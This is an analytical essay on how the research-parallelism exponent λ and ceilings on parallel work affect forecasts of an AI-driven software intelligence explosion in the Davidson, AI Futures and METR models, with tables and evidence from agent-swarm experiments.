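Once AI does all the research, the three sources of growth no longer protect the forecast from λ to the same extent. With hardware fixed, what matters is again whether λα is larger than β. Davidson gives physical equipment no share of the work in software research, so α is 1. Returns of 1.25 mean that each doubling of software takes 1/1.25, or 0.8, doublings of the running total, which makes β 0.8. Each doubling of software is therefore quicker than the last only if:

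**1.25 × λ > 1, which means λ > 0.8**

At the default exponent of 0.7, each doubling takes longer than the last, so software alone cannot cause runaway growth, although growth in chips and spending can still speed up progress. At 0.9, software alone would cause runaway growth.

Anyone who changes λ in the playground and leaves the returns alone is therefore holding β fixed, the choice that makes λ matter most.

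Davidson's 2023 returns of 1.25 are not directly comparable with Davidson and Houlden's central r of 1.2, because r already includes λ, while the 2023 model applies λ separately. Multiplying the 2023 figure by λ = 0.7 gives an equivalent r of 0.875, so the software loop is clearly on the slowing side in the 2023 model and just on the accelerating side in the later one.

This comparison assumes that the 1.25 describes returns to research input adjusted for crowding. If it comes from comparing growth in software with growth in the number of researchers, it already reflects crowding, and applying λ counts crowding twice. With a λ of 0.7, the returns to adjusted input would then be about 1.8, and the software loop would accelerate.

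Kokotajlo disputed the 1.25 for another reason. Davidson had halved the returns from 2.5, and Kokotajlo thought 2.5 was more consistent with the evidence. With returns of 2.5, the threshold for λ falls from 0.8 to 0.4, well below the default of 0.7. Halving the returns has the same effect on whether software runs away as halving λ from 0.7 to 0.35. The disagreement about returns therefore matters as much as a disagreement over most of the plausible range for λ.

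The table shows what each choice implies for the period after full automation, with hardware held fixed. Davidson expects AI to increase software research effort more than tenfold at that point, and puts the recent pace of software progress at roughly one doubling a year. The calculation uses a tenfold increase, so the first doubling takes 12/10^λ months. Each later doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before, where β is 0.8 for returns of 1.25 and 0.4 for returns of 2.5.

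| λ | First doubling (months) | Five doublings, returns of 1.25 (months) | Five doublings, returns of 2.5 (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.5 | 157 | 75 |
| 0.3 | 6.0 | 68 | 35 |
| 0.5 | 3.8 | 30 | 17 |
| 0.7 | 2.4 | 14 | 8 |
| 1 | 1.2 | 5 | 3 |

Across values of λ from 0.3 to 1, the time for a 32-fold improvement in software varies about fifteenfold with the lower returns and elevenfold with the higher ones. The time to cross the gap before full automation varies by only about a third. The software time is more sensitive to λ because research input jumps tenfold at once, and each improvement in software then feeds straight back into research. Davidson's best guess was that AI would go from matching people at every cognitive task to far surpassing them in less than a year, mainly because of that jump. At a λ of 0.3, the first software doubling alone would take half a year.

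Hardware would not really stay fixed, and growth in chips would help most when λ is near the threshold. If computing power grows at a steady rate and software research stays fully automated, software eventually grows at a multiple of that rate:

**software growth = growth of computing power × 1.25λ / (1 − 1.25λ)**

The multiple is 0.6 when λ is 0.3, 3 when λ is 0.6 and 7 when λ is 0.7, and it becomes infinite at 0.8. Raising λ from 0.6 to 0.7 therefore more than doubles the long-run pace of software progress. Davidson's default is just below 0.8, so a forecast of what follows full automation is much more sensitive to λ than a forecast of when full automation arrives.

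Davidson gave a reason to doubt that a low λ would slow progress this much. If crowding is severe, a developer can run fewer copies and make each one think faster. Suppose the same computing power can run 1,000 copies at normal speed or 10 copies at 100 times normal speed. If crowding affects only the number of copies, the 10 fast copies do four times as much as the 1,000 slower ones at a λ of 0.7, and 63 times as much at 0.1, so a harsher penalty increases the benefit of running fewer, faster copies. The 2023 model does not capture this because, as Kokotajlo objected, it applies λ to all research input, regardless of what made the input grow. The forecasts in the lowest rows of the table are therefore probably too slow.

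Davidson also defended 0.7 against Kannegieter's lower figures by arguing that the model's assumed growth in research reflects how quickly the number of people working on a problem could rise, not how quickly spending on them could. An exponent estimated from spending is low partly because salaries rise, so using it with Davidson's input would adjust for salary growth that the input doesn't include.

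The interaction between λ and the returns is also a problem for any analysis that changes one input at a time. Epoch AI calls its own published analysis of which parameters matter most "superficial". In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, the reviewer objects that the report's sensitivity analysis varies each input while holding the others at their defaults, which misleads if the effect of one depends on the values of the rest. The reviewer wanted Davidson to average each input's effect over many values of the others, and to test inputs in pairs. With returns at 1.25, moving λ from 0.5 to 0.3 slows a software loop that was already slowing. With returns at 2.5, the same move turns an accelerating loop into a slowing one, which an analysis that kept the returns at 1.25 would miss.

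## Varying the exponent in the AI Futures and METR models

The AI Futures forecasters apply λ only to coding labour, not to all research input as Davidson did in 2023, so it has less influence on their forecasts. METR's simpler model is also fairly insensitive to its labour exponent. But in both models, λ also determines how a modeller should enter measurements of how much AI already speeds up research, and this can change a forecast by years.

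### From coding labour to research effort

After raising coding labour to λ, the AI Futures forecasters combine it with experiment compute to get experiment throughput, the rate at which a project gets through experiments:

**experiment throughput = (w × K^ρ + (1 − w) × J^ρ)^(1/ρ)**

K is experiment compute raised to the power 0.65, J is coding labour raised to λ, and w is the weight on compute. The substitution parameter, ρ (rho), sets how well one input can replace the other. If ρ were 1, coding labour could completely replace compute. If it were 0, the formula would reduce to the law of motion's L^α × C^(1−α), in which enough of one input can always make up for a shortage of the other. Below 0, neither can fully replace the other, and adding only one eventually stops helping.

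The forecasters' median for ρ is −0.155, slightly below 0. METR reports that when Kwa asked Lifland why the group did not use 0, Lifland answered that progress would then become infinite if compute grew without limit while labour stayed the same. Kwa found that outcome less implausible than Lifland did, since unlimited compute might let developers find in months algorithms that would otherwise take people billions of years.

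With equal weights, ten times more experiment compute doubles throughput. If λ is 0.5, ten times more coders multiply throughput by 1.7, and a project would need about 20 times more coders to double it.

### A thousand times more coders

Suppose that coding labour grows a thousandfold, compute stays the same and the weights are equal. K is then 1. With λ at 0.5, J is 1,000^0.5, or 31.6, and the steps are:

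**31.6^(−0.155) = 0.585**

**0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.585 = 0.793**

**0.793^(−1/0.155) = 4.5**

The project gets through experiments 4.5 times as fast. The same calculation gives 2.6 times at a λ of 0.3 and 13 times at a λ of 1. With unlimited coders the coding term shrinks to zero, which limits the speedup from coding alone to 0.5^(−1/0.155), or 87.5 times.

Getting even halfway to that limit would take a 1.25 million-fold increase in serial-equivalent coding labour. If ρ were 0 and there were no limit, the three results would be 2.8, 5.6 and 32 instead of 2.6, 4.5 and 13. The shortage of compute therefore reduces the gain from extra coders only slightly at a λ of 0.3, where crowding has already shrunk it, but by more than half at a λ of 1.

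Equal weights are only an illustration. The forecasters estimate that unlimited coding labour would make research between 2 and 201 times faster (90 per cent range). If ρ stays at −0.155, each value in that range implies a different weight on compute. The table shows the effect of a thousandfold increase in coding labour in each case.

| Limit with unlimited coding labour | Implied weight on compute | λ = 0.3 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 |
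|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 0.90 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| 20 times | 0.63 | 2.0 | 2.9 | 6.1 |
| 87.5 times (equal weights) | 0.50 | 2.6 | 4.5 | 13 |
| 201 times | 0.44 | 2.9 | 5.5 | 19 |

Raising λ from 0.3 to 1 speeds up experiments by 30 per cent if the limit is 2, but more than sixfold if it is 201. At a λ of 0.5, moving from the lowest limit to the highest raises throughput fourfold. Uncertainty about compute therefore matters roughly as much here as uncertainty about crowding, and λ has little effect if compute is very scarce.

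### Why taste escapes the penalty

Research effort is experiment throughput multiplied by research taste. The forecasters set the median human researcher's taste at 1 and put a researcher at the 99.9th percentile, about three standard deviations higher, at 3.7. Each standard deviation therefore makes experiments about one and a half times as valuable. AI systems gain a fixed number of standard deviations each time effective compute doubles, and they replace the human researchers they surpass. On this scale, an AI nine standard deviations above the median would choose experiments about 45 times as well as the median researcher. Extending the human scale that far is a guess, because nobody has worked with a researcher that good.

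According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the fastest takeoffs usually involve a "taste-only singularity", in which AI progress accelerates through better taste alone, with no extra compute and no improvement in coding. Under those conditions throughput is constant, and the growth rate of software depends on only two things. Let m be the number of times taste doubles when software doubles. Then:

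**growth rate of software ∝ S^m × S^(−β) = S^(m−β)**

Progress accelerates if m is greater than β. The median values are 0.248 for m and 0.315 for β, so each doubling of software takes about 5 per cent longer than the last. Taste doubles about once for every four doublings of software, so each doubling of taste takes 20 per cent longer than the last. But in 38 per cent of simulations, each doubling takes less time than the last.

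This condition does not contain λ, unlike Davidson and Houlden's λα > β, because the AI Futures forecasters count much of the gain from better software as better judgement about which experiments to run, not as extra researchers who crowd one another.

In a takeoff, coding labour would grow too, and λ applies to it. Suppose that a project already has a thousand times today's coding labour, and that each doubling of software also doubles the coding labour it can run. With equal weights, each doubling of coding labour raises throughput by 9 per cent at a λ of 0.3, 14 per cent at 0.5 and 19 per cent at 1. Taste alone left the pace about 4.5 per cent lower after each software doubling, so any of these gains would turn the slowdown into an acceleration. But if unlimited coding labour could only double the pace of research, the gains are 1.6, 2.2 and 2.6 per cent, and progress slows at every value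 of λ. In both cases λ changes how quickly the pace rises or falls, but the scarcity of compute determines whether it rises or falls.

λ can still affect how fast the takeoff starts. In the table above, a project with a thousand times more coders starts five times as fast at a λ of 1 as at 0.3 when the weights are equal. Taste then multiplies whichever starting pace the project has. The AI Futures Project expects further coding gains to matter less and less as compute becomes the constraint, so this head start should grow more slowly than the contribution from taste.

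### What moves the AI Futures forecasts

The group published a sensitivity analysis of its 33-parameter model, and λ does not stand out in it. The arrival date of the Automated Coder depends mainly on the trend in "time horizon", the length of the coding tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take people. The most important parameter is whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last. METR notes that this parameter alone can move the arrival date from 2028 to 2049. The current doubling time and the time horizon that an Automated Coder would need also matter a great deal.

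The time from the Automated Coder to superintelligence is most sensitive to how fast AI taste improves as effective compute grows. Six other inputs can stretch that period beyond six and a half years:

- the gap between an AI that matches the best researchers and one that beats top experts at nearly everything
- the growth rate of software efficiency in 2024
- the advantage in taste of the best human researchers over the median one
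- the slowdown from having a tenth of the experiment compute
- the pace of research with unlimited coding labour
- the taste of the first Automated Coder.

Two of these describe how compute limits research, so the compute constraint again matters more than crowding. λ also has little effect before the Automated Coder arrives, because there is too little AI labour. Early in 2026 the group estimated that coding assistants were worth as much as having 1.8 times as many engineers. With equal weights, this would raise throughput by 9 per cent at a λ of 0.3 and by 33 per cent at a λ of 1.

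With Lifland's parameters, the December 2025 model gave a 26 per cent chance that superintelligence would follow the Automated Coder within a year and a 43 per cent chance within three years. Lifland raised the three-year figure to 60 per cent by hand, partly because a project with vast amounts of labour could move to research that needs fewer experiments. The model doesn't include this shift, which would weaken the compute limit and make λ matter more.

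The AI Futures Project revised its forecasts three times in 2026, each time for reasons other than crowding. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gives the medians as of August as January 2030 for Lifland, November 2027 for Kokotajlo and January 2029 for Halstead. By then the group had also begun to simulate the training run that a developer needs before it can use an improved algorithm, which slowed the takeoff somewhat. Lifland raised the rate at which AI taste improves from 2.1 to 2.3 after seeing early results from a forthcoming test of research taste.

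The November revision was much larger. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) rests largely on evidence that Anthropic had the right to redact, and the company removed most of what METR had found most informative. According to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), METR estimated that progress was about twice the historical rate, would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI. Lifland and colleagues converted this into a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI. Their most aggressive forecast from August had given less than a 4 per cent chance to a speed-up that large by November.

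They then kept only the simulations that matched the 1.7-fold figure. In these, the median date for a "Superhuman AI Researcher", an AI that makes all human researchers on a project obsolete, was February 2027. Simulations that also matched a 1.2-fold speed-up in May gave later dates, because they imply slower growth than most of those that match only the November figure. All of the forecasters now expect this milestone in 2027. A single measurement of current acceleration changed their forecast by more than a year, and no published test of λ in their model has shown an effect that large.

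### METR's eight parameters

Kwa built METR's model as a simplification of the AI Futures Model, with eight parameters instead of 33. Kwa also made the cautious assumptions that AI never does quite all of AI research, that tasks cannot substitute for one another, and that time horizons do not grow faster than exponentially. The median simulation still reaches 99 per cent automation of AI research in 2032. In most simulations, research output rises 300- to 3,000-fold by 2035.

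Kwa varied each parameter in turn, drawing the others at random from their ranges. The two with large effects were β, the difficulty exponent, and the "automation velocity", which measures how much more capable AI must become to take over a given share of the remaining work. With β at 0.9, near the top of its range, the forecast is still 2034. The median date reaches 2036 only if moving from 50 to 73 per cent automation takes a 37-fold gain in efficiency. The other parameters, including the labour share, had modest effects.

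Kwa thought readers might expect the labour share to matter a lot, and explains that it doesn't because both inputs grow quickly. A rough calculation using values from the middle of the model's ranges illustrates this. Between the start of 2026 and the start of 2032, hiring multiplies human labour by about 11. If automation rises from 37.5 to 99 per cent over the same period, people concentrate on a much smaller set of tasks, and the two effects together increase labour on each remaining task about 670-fold. Compute grows about 140-fold. If the two exponents add up to 0.9, research input grows about 140-fold with a labour share of 0.35 and about 100-fold with a share of 0.12.

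Lowering the labour share also gives compute more weight, but a lower λ should not, because crowding among researchers does not make experiments more valuable. To test λ alone, the modeller should lower the labour exponent and leave the compute exponent unchanged. Solving Kwa's equations in half-year steps gives a rough idea of the difference. The calculation sets β to 0.65, the midpoint of the range for automation velocity, and assumes, as Kwa does, that software starts out improving fivefold a year.

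| Change | Labour exponent | Compute exponent | 99 per cent automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour share at the top of its range, 0.35 | 0.315 | 0.585 | End of 2032 |
| Labour share at the bottom of its range, 0.12 | 0.108 | 0.792 | Early 2033 |
| λ halved from the first row | 0.158 | 0.585 | End of 2033 |

Moving the labour share across its whole range pushes the forecast back by two or three months, while halving λ pushes it back by about a year. The two exponents in the last row add up to 0.74, which is below the minimum of 0.8 that Kwa allowed, so none of the published simulations covers this case. A one-year delay is modest for such a large change in λ, and smaller than the effect of a high β.

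These results are about when AI will automate research, and they provide little information about takeoff speed. Kwa's model does not include research taste as a separate skill, so it has no equivalent of the taste-only singularity, and progress cannot accelerate without limit unless its inputs do. Kwa warns that takeoff could be faster than the model predicts if superhuman taste makes research far more efficient. Kwa also could not check the model against the past, because AI automated very little research before 2025.

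### Eight times as much code

Both models need an estimate of how much AI helps researchers today. In a July 2026 note for METR, Kwa defined two forms this estimate can take. A *serial* uplift of X means that AI is as useful as making every researcher X times faster at everything, while a *parallel* uplift of X means that it is as useful as having X times as many researchers.

The note starts from a figure that Anthropic published. In the second quarter of 2026, its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as they had between 2021 and 2024. Coding is only part of research, so Kwa assumed that researchers had spent half of their time on it and that AI did nothing for the other half. In the simplest version, the serial uplift is the increase in code raised to the share of time spent coding:

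**8^0.5 = 2.83**

The 0.5 here is the share of the job that AI speeds up. It is unrelated to λ, although the AI Futures default for λ is also 0.5.

The estimated overall uplift changes little if code and other research work are better or worse substitutes than this version assumes. If they are poor substitutes, researchers must have moved much of their time away from coding, so AI must have sped up coding about 23-fold for them to produce eight times as much code. The overall uplift is then 2.75. If they are good substitutes, researchers now spend nearly all of their time coding, so a 4.2-fold speed-up is enough, and the overall uplift is 3.07.

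The quality of the code is a bigger problem. If AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, the uplift falls to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI may also write longer code for the same purpose. Based on an earlier METR trial, the code might be 1.83 times as long, though the margin of error is wide, and allowing for that as well lowers the uplift to about 2. Researchers may also use AI to write code that they would never have written by hand. Nate Rush, a colleague at METR, thought that these effects combined could invalidate the argument and that Kwa had relied too much on a single metric. Kwa's central estimate was about 2.5, not counting any help with work other than coding.

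Overall progress speeds up by less than the researchers do, because it also depends on compute. With a weight of 0.55 on serial labour, which Kwa took from Greenblatt, an uplift of 2.83 makes overall progress 1.77 times as fast. Doubling it would take an uplift of about 3.5.

### How λ changes the starting point

In METR's simple model, 1/(1 − f) is a parallel uplift, where f is the share of research tasks that AI can do. A modeller with a serial measurement must therefore raise it to the power 1/λ to convert it. The table does this for a serial uplift of 2.83. The last column gives the time from that point to 99 per cent automation, if effective compute keeps growing 13-fold a year (fivefold from software and 2.6-fold from hardware) and automation velocity is at the midpoint of its range.

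| λ | Equivalent increase in researchers | Share of research already automated | Years to 99 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 32 times | 97 per cent | 1.3 |
| 0.5 | 8 times | 88 per cent | 2.9 |
| 0.7 | 4.4 times | 77 per cent | 3.7 |
| 1 | 2.8 times | 65 per cent | 4.4 |

Here a harsher penalty brings automation closer, though it delays automation everywhere else in the model. If extra researchers add little, AI must already be doing the work of very many of them to produce the observed speed-up. The three-year spread is larger than the one-year delay from halving λ in the equations. Kokotajlo's objection to Davidson's model is that researchers who hand tasks to AI gain speed rather than extra colleagues. If he is right, f would be 65 per cent at every value of λ, and the spread would disappear.

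The AI Futures group's August revision avoids most of this problem. Early in the year the group had calibrated its model to a parallel uplift, the 1.8 times as many engineers, which is equivalent to a speed-up of 1.2 if λ is 0.3, 1.3 if λ is 0.5 and 1.8 if λ is 1. Lifland and colleagues now give most weight to how much AI speeds up coders, which Kokotajlo puts at 2 times, and to how quickly that speed-up is growing. In their full model the median speed-up at the Automated Coder is 32, equivalent to about 1,000 times as many coders if λ is 0.5 and about 100,000 times as many if λ is 0.3. With equal weights, coding 32 times faster raises experiment throughput 4.5 times at either λ, so λ hardly affects the result once the modeller has measured speed directly.

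After METR's November assessment, Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, used the doubled pace of progress to estimate the serial uplift to researchers' labour. Software is only one source of that progress, so software improvement must have sped up by about 2 to 3 times. Researchers' labour is only about half of what produces software improvement, so its serial uplift must be the square of that speed-up, or 4 to 9 times. After allowing for ideas becoming harder to find during the faster year, Cotra arrived at roughly 10 times, but stressed that the true figure could be much higher or lower. Anthropic's staff informally reported about 12.

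Cotra compares this to each researcher living through ten days for every day that passes outside, and warns against picturing it as a team of ten in place of each researcher. Matching that by hiring would take 100 times as many researchers if λ is 0.5, and about 2,200 times as many if λ is 0.3. Cotra doubts that any number of hires would have been enough, a possibility that no constant λ above zero can represent.

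## Whether one exponent can hold for millions of AI researchers

If the parallelism exponent, λ, is constant and above zero, a large enough team can finish any research project in as short a time as you like. Suppose the engineers at Trammell's robot factory would need a year to double its productivity. At a λ of 0.6, a team 74 million times as large would do it in ten minutes. Crowding alone never stops progress in any model that uses λ. The AI Futures forecasters do limit what extra coders can achieve, but their limit comes from experiment compute.

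Trammell argues that this extrapolation is implausible and that the models leave out a parameter. At any moment, the available tools allow only so many researchers to do useful work at once, and adding more achieves nothing. Better tools can raise this limit. An accurate enough simulator of the factory's production line, for example, would let engineers test many changes at the same time. Trammell calls such tools "parallelization technology" and gives Anthropic's agent teams, which coordinate many AI agents on one project, as an example.

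### The smaller of two numbers

In Trammell's model, whichever is scarcer sets the pace of research:

**effective research input = the smaller of raw research input and the ceiling on parallel work**

Suppose λ is 0.6 and a company runs a million copies of an AI researcher. With no ceiling, they speed up research as much as making a single researcher 4,000 times faster, since 1,000,000^0.6 is about 4,000. If no more than 10,000 copies can work usefully at once, the gain is 10,000^0.6, or about 250. The last column of the table shows the constant exponent that would give the same gain in a model without a ceiling.

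| AI copies | Gain with no ceiling | Gain with a ceiling of 10,000 | Constant λ that gives the same gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 250 | 250 | 0.6 |
| 1 million | 4,000 | 250 | 0.4 |
| 100 million | 63,000 | 250 | 0.3 |
| 1 billion | 250,000 | 250 | 0.27 |

No single exponent fits every row. A λ of 0.4 gives the right answer for a million copies but too high a figure for a billion. With a real ceiling, the exponent would probably fall gradually as the team grows, much as Greenblatt's intuitions about small and large teams suggested.

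Historical data provide little evidence of where the ceiling lies. Trammell thinks coordination tools have usually improved fast enough that a shortage of researchers was the more important limit, and the data cannot show a limit that nobody has reached. Even a perfect estimate of λ from the past century would therefore not settle what happens with a million copies. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* similarly warns that returns to research measured during steady growth may not hold once AI starts improving itself quickly.

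### Three ways an explosion can go

Trammell's article describes three cases in words, and the law of motion turns them into inequalities. Let N be the number of AI copies and M the largest number that can work usefully at once. After full automation, with hardware fixed, the pace of software progress follows:

**growth rate of software ∝ (the smaller of N and M)^(λα) × S^(−β)**

N doubles whenever software, S, doubles. Suppose the ceiling, M, grows in proportion to S^μ, where μ (mu) measures how strongly better software raises it. The ceiling doubles along with software if μ is 1 and stays fixed if μ is 0.

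**The explosion is unchanged if μ ≥ 1.** The ceiling rises at least as fast as the number of copies, so it never becomes a constraint. As in the standard models, progress accelerates if r, the returns to software research, is above 1.

**The explosion is slower if 1/r < μ < 1.** The ceiling grows more slowly than the number of copies, but still faster than the research input needed to keep progress steady, which grows as S^(1/r). Each doubling of software still takes less time than the last, but by a smaller margin.

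If μ = 1/r, growth is steady, because the ceiling rises just fast enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Automation can make progress faster than before, but the pace does not keep increasing. If μ is below 1/r, progress slows.

Trammell applies the ceiling to all research input, not just to copies, but the same three cases follow if experiment compute is fixed.

The table applies these conditions to Davidson and Houlden's central values, with r at 1.2 and an initial speed-up of 8. It assumes that the copies reach the ceiling on the first day and that software has no physical limit.

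| μ | Rise in the ceiling per doubling of software | Ten doublings (months) | Time until software becomes infinite (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | At least 100 per cent | 3.2 | 11 |
| 0.9 | 87 per cent | 3.5 | 27 |
| 0.83 | 78 per cent | 3.75 | Never |
| 0.5 | 41 per cent | 5.2 | Never |
| 0 | None | 9.2 | Never |

If r is 1.2, the slower explosion requires a ceiling that rises by between 78 and 100 per cent each time software doubles. That narrow range widens quickly as r rises. The minimum falls to just over 41 per cent if r is 2, and to 21 per cent if r is 3.6, the top of Davidson and Houlden's range. The ceiling is therefore a much greater concern if returns to software research are only slightly above 1 than if they are high.

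The ceiling has less effect on the early months. Even if it stayed fixed, software would double ten times in about nine months, compared with two and a half years at the recent rate, because the initial speed-up has already happened. A low ceiling could also shrink that speed-up. If only a tenth of the copies could work usefully on the first day, progress would start half as fast and all the times in the table would double.

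The ceiling might also start well above the number of copies. If it initially allows a hundred times as many copies as the company has, and μ is 0.5, the copies would catch up with it after about 13 doublings of software, or roughly four months at Davidson and Houlden's central values. The standard model would be right until then, and afterwards each doubling would take longer than the last.

Coordination tools might instead improve at a steady pace that doesn't depend on software progress. Once the ceiling limits research, software would eventually grow r times as fast as the ceiling. With r at 1.2 and a ceiling that doubles every year, software would double 1.2 times a year, less than a third of the recent pace. The ceiling would have to double about every 3.6 months to sustain the recent pace.

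μ may itself depend on research. Trammell treats raising the ceiling on parallel work as a research problem with the same constraints as any other. If a company has a million copies and only 10,000 can help with algorithms, it can move the other 990,000 to building better coordination tools without slowing its main project. But the work on those tools has its own ceiling, and some of its steps have to wait for others.

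### Where the ceiling comes from

Trammell argues that no number of chips would let a company remove the ceiling by running every possible experiment at once, because there are far too many possibilities. Even if each parameter were a single bit, a model with 10 trillion parameters would have 2^(10 trillion) possible settings. Light would take vastly longer than the age of the universe to cross a device that could store them all. Researchers therefore have to choose which experiments to run, and they choose better after seeing earlier results.

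Chai (2026), in *Predictable Swarm Scaling*, simulates AI agents working on problems with this structure. Each problem is a network of steps, and agents can start a step only after finishing the steps it builds on. New steps are variants of earlier ones, as in a trial-and-error search for a good way to train a language model, and steps deeper in the network generally take longer. Chai scores each run both by the share of steps the agents finish and by the highest value among those steps. Takeoff modellers need something closer to the second score, because trying twice as many training recipes helps a company only if one of the extra recipes is better than its previous best.

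Any network of this kind has a longest chain of dependent steps, which sets a minimum time for the work. Suppose a problem has 1,000 one-day steps and its longest chain has 50. One agent needs 1,000 days. Ten agents need about 100 if they always have enough work ready, which implies an exponent close to 1. But no number of agents can finish in less than 50 days, so the largest possible speed-up is 20. A researcher who measured the exponent with ten agents and applied it to a million would predict a speed-up of almost a million.

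Faster thinking doesn't remove this limit if the chain consists of experiments, as in the AI Futures group's simulation of research teams. According to Trammell, only technical advances such as faster chips can shorten an experiment. If the length of experiments sets the ceiling, a company therefore can't escape it by running more copies or by running fewer, faster ones.

Coordination limits the thinking part of research, because agents have to keep up with each other's results. If each of a million agents wrote a 1,000-token summary of its work every day, the summaries would total a billion tokens. (A token is a piece of text about the length of a short word.) Ord, a philosopher who has studied how groups of agents scale, says that GPT-5.6 Sol has a context window of a million tokens, which is the amount of text it can consider at once. An agent with that window could fit a thousandth of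 the day's summaries in it, and would still not have seen the work behind them.

### How AI copies differ from human teams

Trammell expects the move from human to AI researchers to produce a large one-off rise in the number that can work together, because AI copies can share knowledge, code and experiment logs from the start. AI researchers would presumably also not leave to found rival companies, and according to some growth models their staying would speed up technology a great deal. Some of this gain would appear in a model as a higher λ and some as a higher ceiling.

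Developers can also train AI systems to cooperate. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) describes many multi-agent systems of the time as the product of elaborate prompts, and predicts that developers will move beyond this. A company cannot retrain all of its human staff overnight to share information better.

The main disadvantage is that copies of one model think alike, as Trammell's hundred Einsteins would, and today's copies vary much less than a human team of the same size. Using several different models doesn't necessarily solve this. Azhar and Warren (2026) report in *Why one AI is better than four* that when they blended several models' answers in an earlier test, the blend kept only about a quarter of the good ideas that had come from a single model.

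They also describe an Anthropic experiment on whether agents use information that only some of them have. Four agents had to decide together. The evidence they all shared pointed to the wrong option, while one or a few of them had the facts that pointed to the right one. After discussion, most model families chose correctly in only 17 to 36 per cent of runs. A single agent with all the evidence was right nearly every time.

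The comparison puts groups at a disadvantage because all the evidence fitted into one agent's context, so there was no reason to split the work among four. A large research effort produces far more evidence than one agent can read, so its agents will always have to divide it, as the four did. Mythos 5, a newer model, did much better than earlier ones, choosing correctly in about 85 per cent of runs. Azhar and Warren do not know why, but the result is some evidence that the difficulty is not permanent.

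Trammell expects that developers will eventually make AI teams more varied than human ones, since neural networks are much easier to change than brains. One commentator on Trammell's work thinks that future agents could share their internal states directly instead of writing to each other. This would remove most of the coordination problem, and the main limit would then be how long experiments take.

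### Better researchers instead of more of them

Davidson gave the strongest defence of a constant exponent when a reader asked why the 2025 model treats smarter AI as if it were more copies. Davidson agreed that a large share of progress, probably most of it, would come from smarter AI. The model converts each gain in ability into the number of extra researchers that would have the same effect.

In Davidson's illustration, a researcher one standard deviation more productive than average is worth three average researchers and raises the pace of progress 1.5 times. The model assumes that every further standard deviation does the same, so an AI five standard deviations above average is worth 243 average researchers and makes progress 7.6 times as fast. In reality, an exceptional researcher might do work that no number of average ones could match. Converting ability into a number of researchers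 still gives the right pace as long as each gain in ability speeds up progress by the same proportion. Davidson called the assumption of constant returns unrealistic for literal copies, but hoped that this error and the error of counting ability as copies would roughly cancel out.

Trammell accepts part of this. Better research taste is one way automation could speed up research without adding researchers, and the ceiling does not apply to it in the same way. The disagreement is about how much of the growth in "copies" is actual copies. Davidson's check suggested that the model may give too much weight to ability. In the model, ten times more effective training compute would make researchers' progress four times as fast, while a calculation from other forecasters' estimates gave 2.2 times. If the lower figure is right, more of the growth has to come from actual copies, and the ceiling matters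 more.

Davidson's earlier suggestion of running fewer, faster copies would also help. In the example with a ceiling of 10,000, a company that could run 10,000 copies at 100 times normal speed would get a 25,000-fold gain, more than the 4,000-fold gain from a million copies with no ceiling. But large speedups are hard to achieve. If the company could make its copies only four times faster, which is what Greenblatt expected from a millionfold increase in effective compute, the gain would be 1,000-fold, a quarter of what the standard formula predicts.

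Another response is that Trammell's ceiling applies only to research. Robots can double their numbers by building more robots, without new ideas, so growth in physical production could accelerate even if software research did not. This is a reason to expect rapid economic growth eventually, but it matters little for models of a software explosion, which hold hardware fixed.

### Experiments that add agents

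Few experiments have varied the number of agents working on one research problem. Trammell wrote in July 2026 that almost nobody had studied how quickly the ceiling rises. Several people have since studied groups of agents, often called swarms, with conflicting results.

The estimate closest to λ is Ord's, as reported by Clark (2026) in *Import AI 475*, a newsletter by a co-founder of Anthropic. Ord found that ten times as many agents achieve as much as one agent using 3 to 5 times as many tokens, which implies a λ between 0.48 and 0.70. A swarm of four agents needed about twice as many tokens in total as a single agent to reach the same performance, or half as many per agent. If the four agents ran side by side, they could in theory finish in half the time, which gives a λ of 0.5.

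These numbers are very close to the range that forecasters had already chosen from human evidence. Ord had hoped for a lower value, which would have made an intelligence explosion less likely. The comparison also fits the definition of λ well, because an agent that uses four times as many tokens in the same period thinks four times faster. If the same exponent held over six tenfold increases, a million agents would do as much research as one agent working between 729 and about 15,600 times faster.

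Ord notes that the data cover fairly short chains of reasoning. Once a single agent exceeds its context window, it has to summarise its earlier work, and its performance probably improves more slowly from then on. Swarms might compare better with a single agent past that point. But agents in a swarm also depend on summaries of each other's work, and Ord suggests that the existing results may already include the effect of this. The measurements also involve no experiments that take days to run, so they leave out one of Trammell's two sources of the ceiling.

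Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, reads the evidence more pessimistically. Naam argues that more agents can solve many problems faster, but that the gains on harder problems shrink very quickly and may stop altogether. When Naam extrapolates the measured gains to a billion agents, they fall orders of magnitude below what forecasters of an intelligence explosion assume. Naam also wants more data and expects to revise the conclusion as they arrive.

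Ord and Naam may both be right, because they measure different things. A single agent also needs many more tokens for each gain on a hard benchmark, so ten agents could match one agent given four times as many tokens and still solve only slightly harder problems. Takeoff modellers use λ to convert the number of researchers into research speed, so Ord's measure suits their equations better. Naam's matters if AI progress depends on breakthroughs that no number of copies of a given model could make, since speed on easier problems would then be a poor guide to progress.

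Naam also cites figures from inside OpenAI, where tokens used per researcher rose 124-fold while experiments per researcher rose 1.6-fold. A power law relating the two would have an exponent of about 0.1. This is not an estimate of λ, because the researchers used tokens for many other purposes and the supply of computing power limits how many experiments they can run. The number of experiments also does not measure their quality.

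Meta's *AIRA₂* (2026) illustrates the opposite problem. It describes an AI research agent whose workers run experiments on many graphics processors at once, without waiting for each other. The number of experiments rose in direct proportion to the number of workers, an exponent of 1. But the paper also identifies a bottleneck that extra workers don't relieve. Over a long search, an agent that picks its best attempt by a validation score starts to choose results that look good only on that score, and its real performance gets worse. Progress on the problem therefore rises more slowly than the number of experiments.

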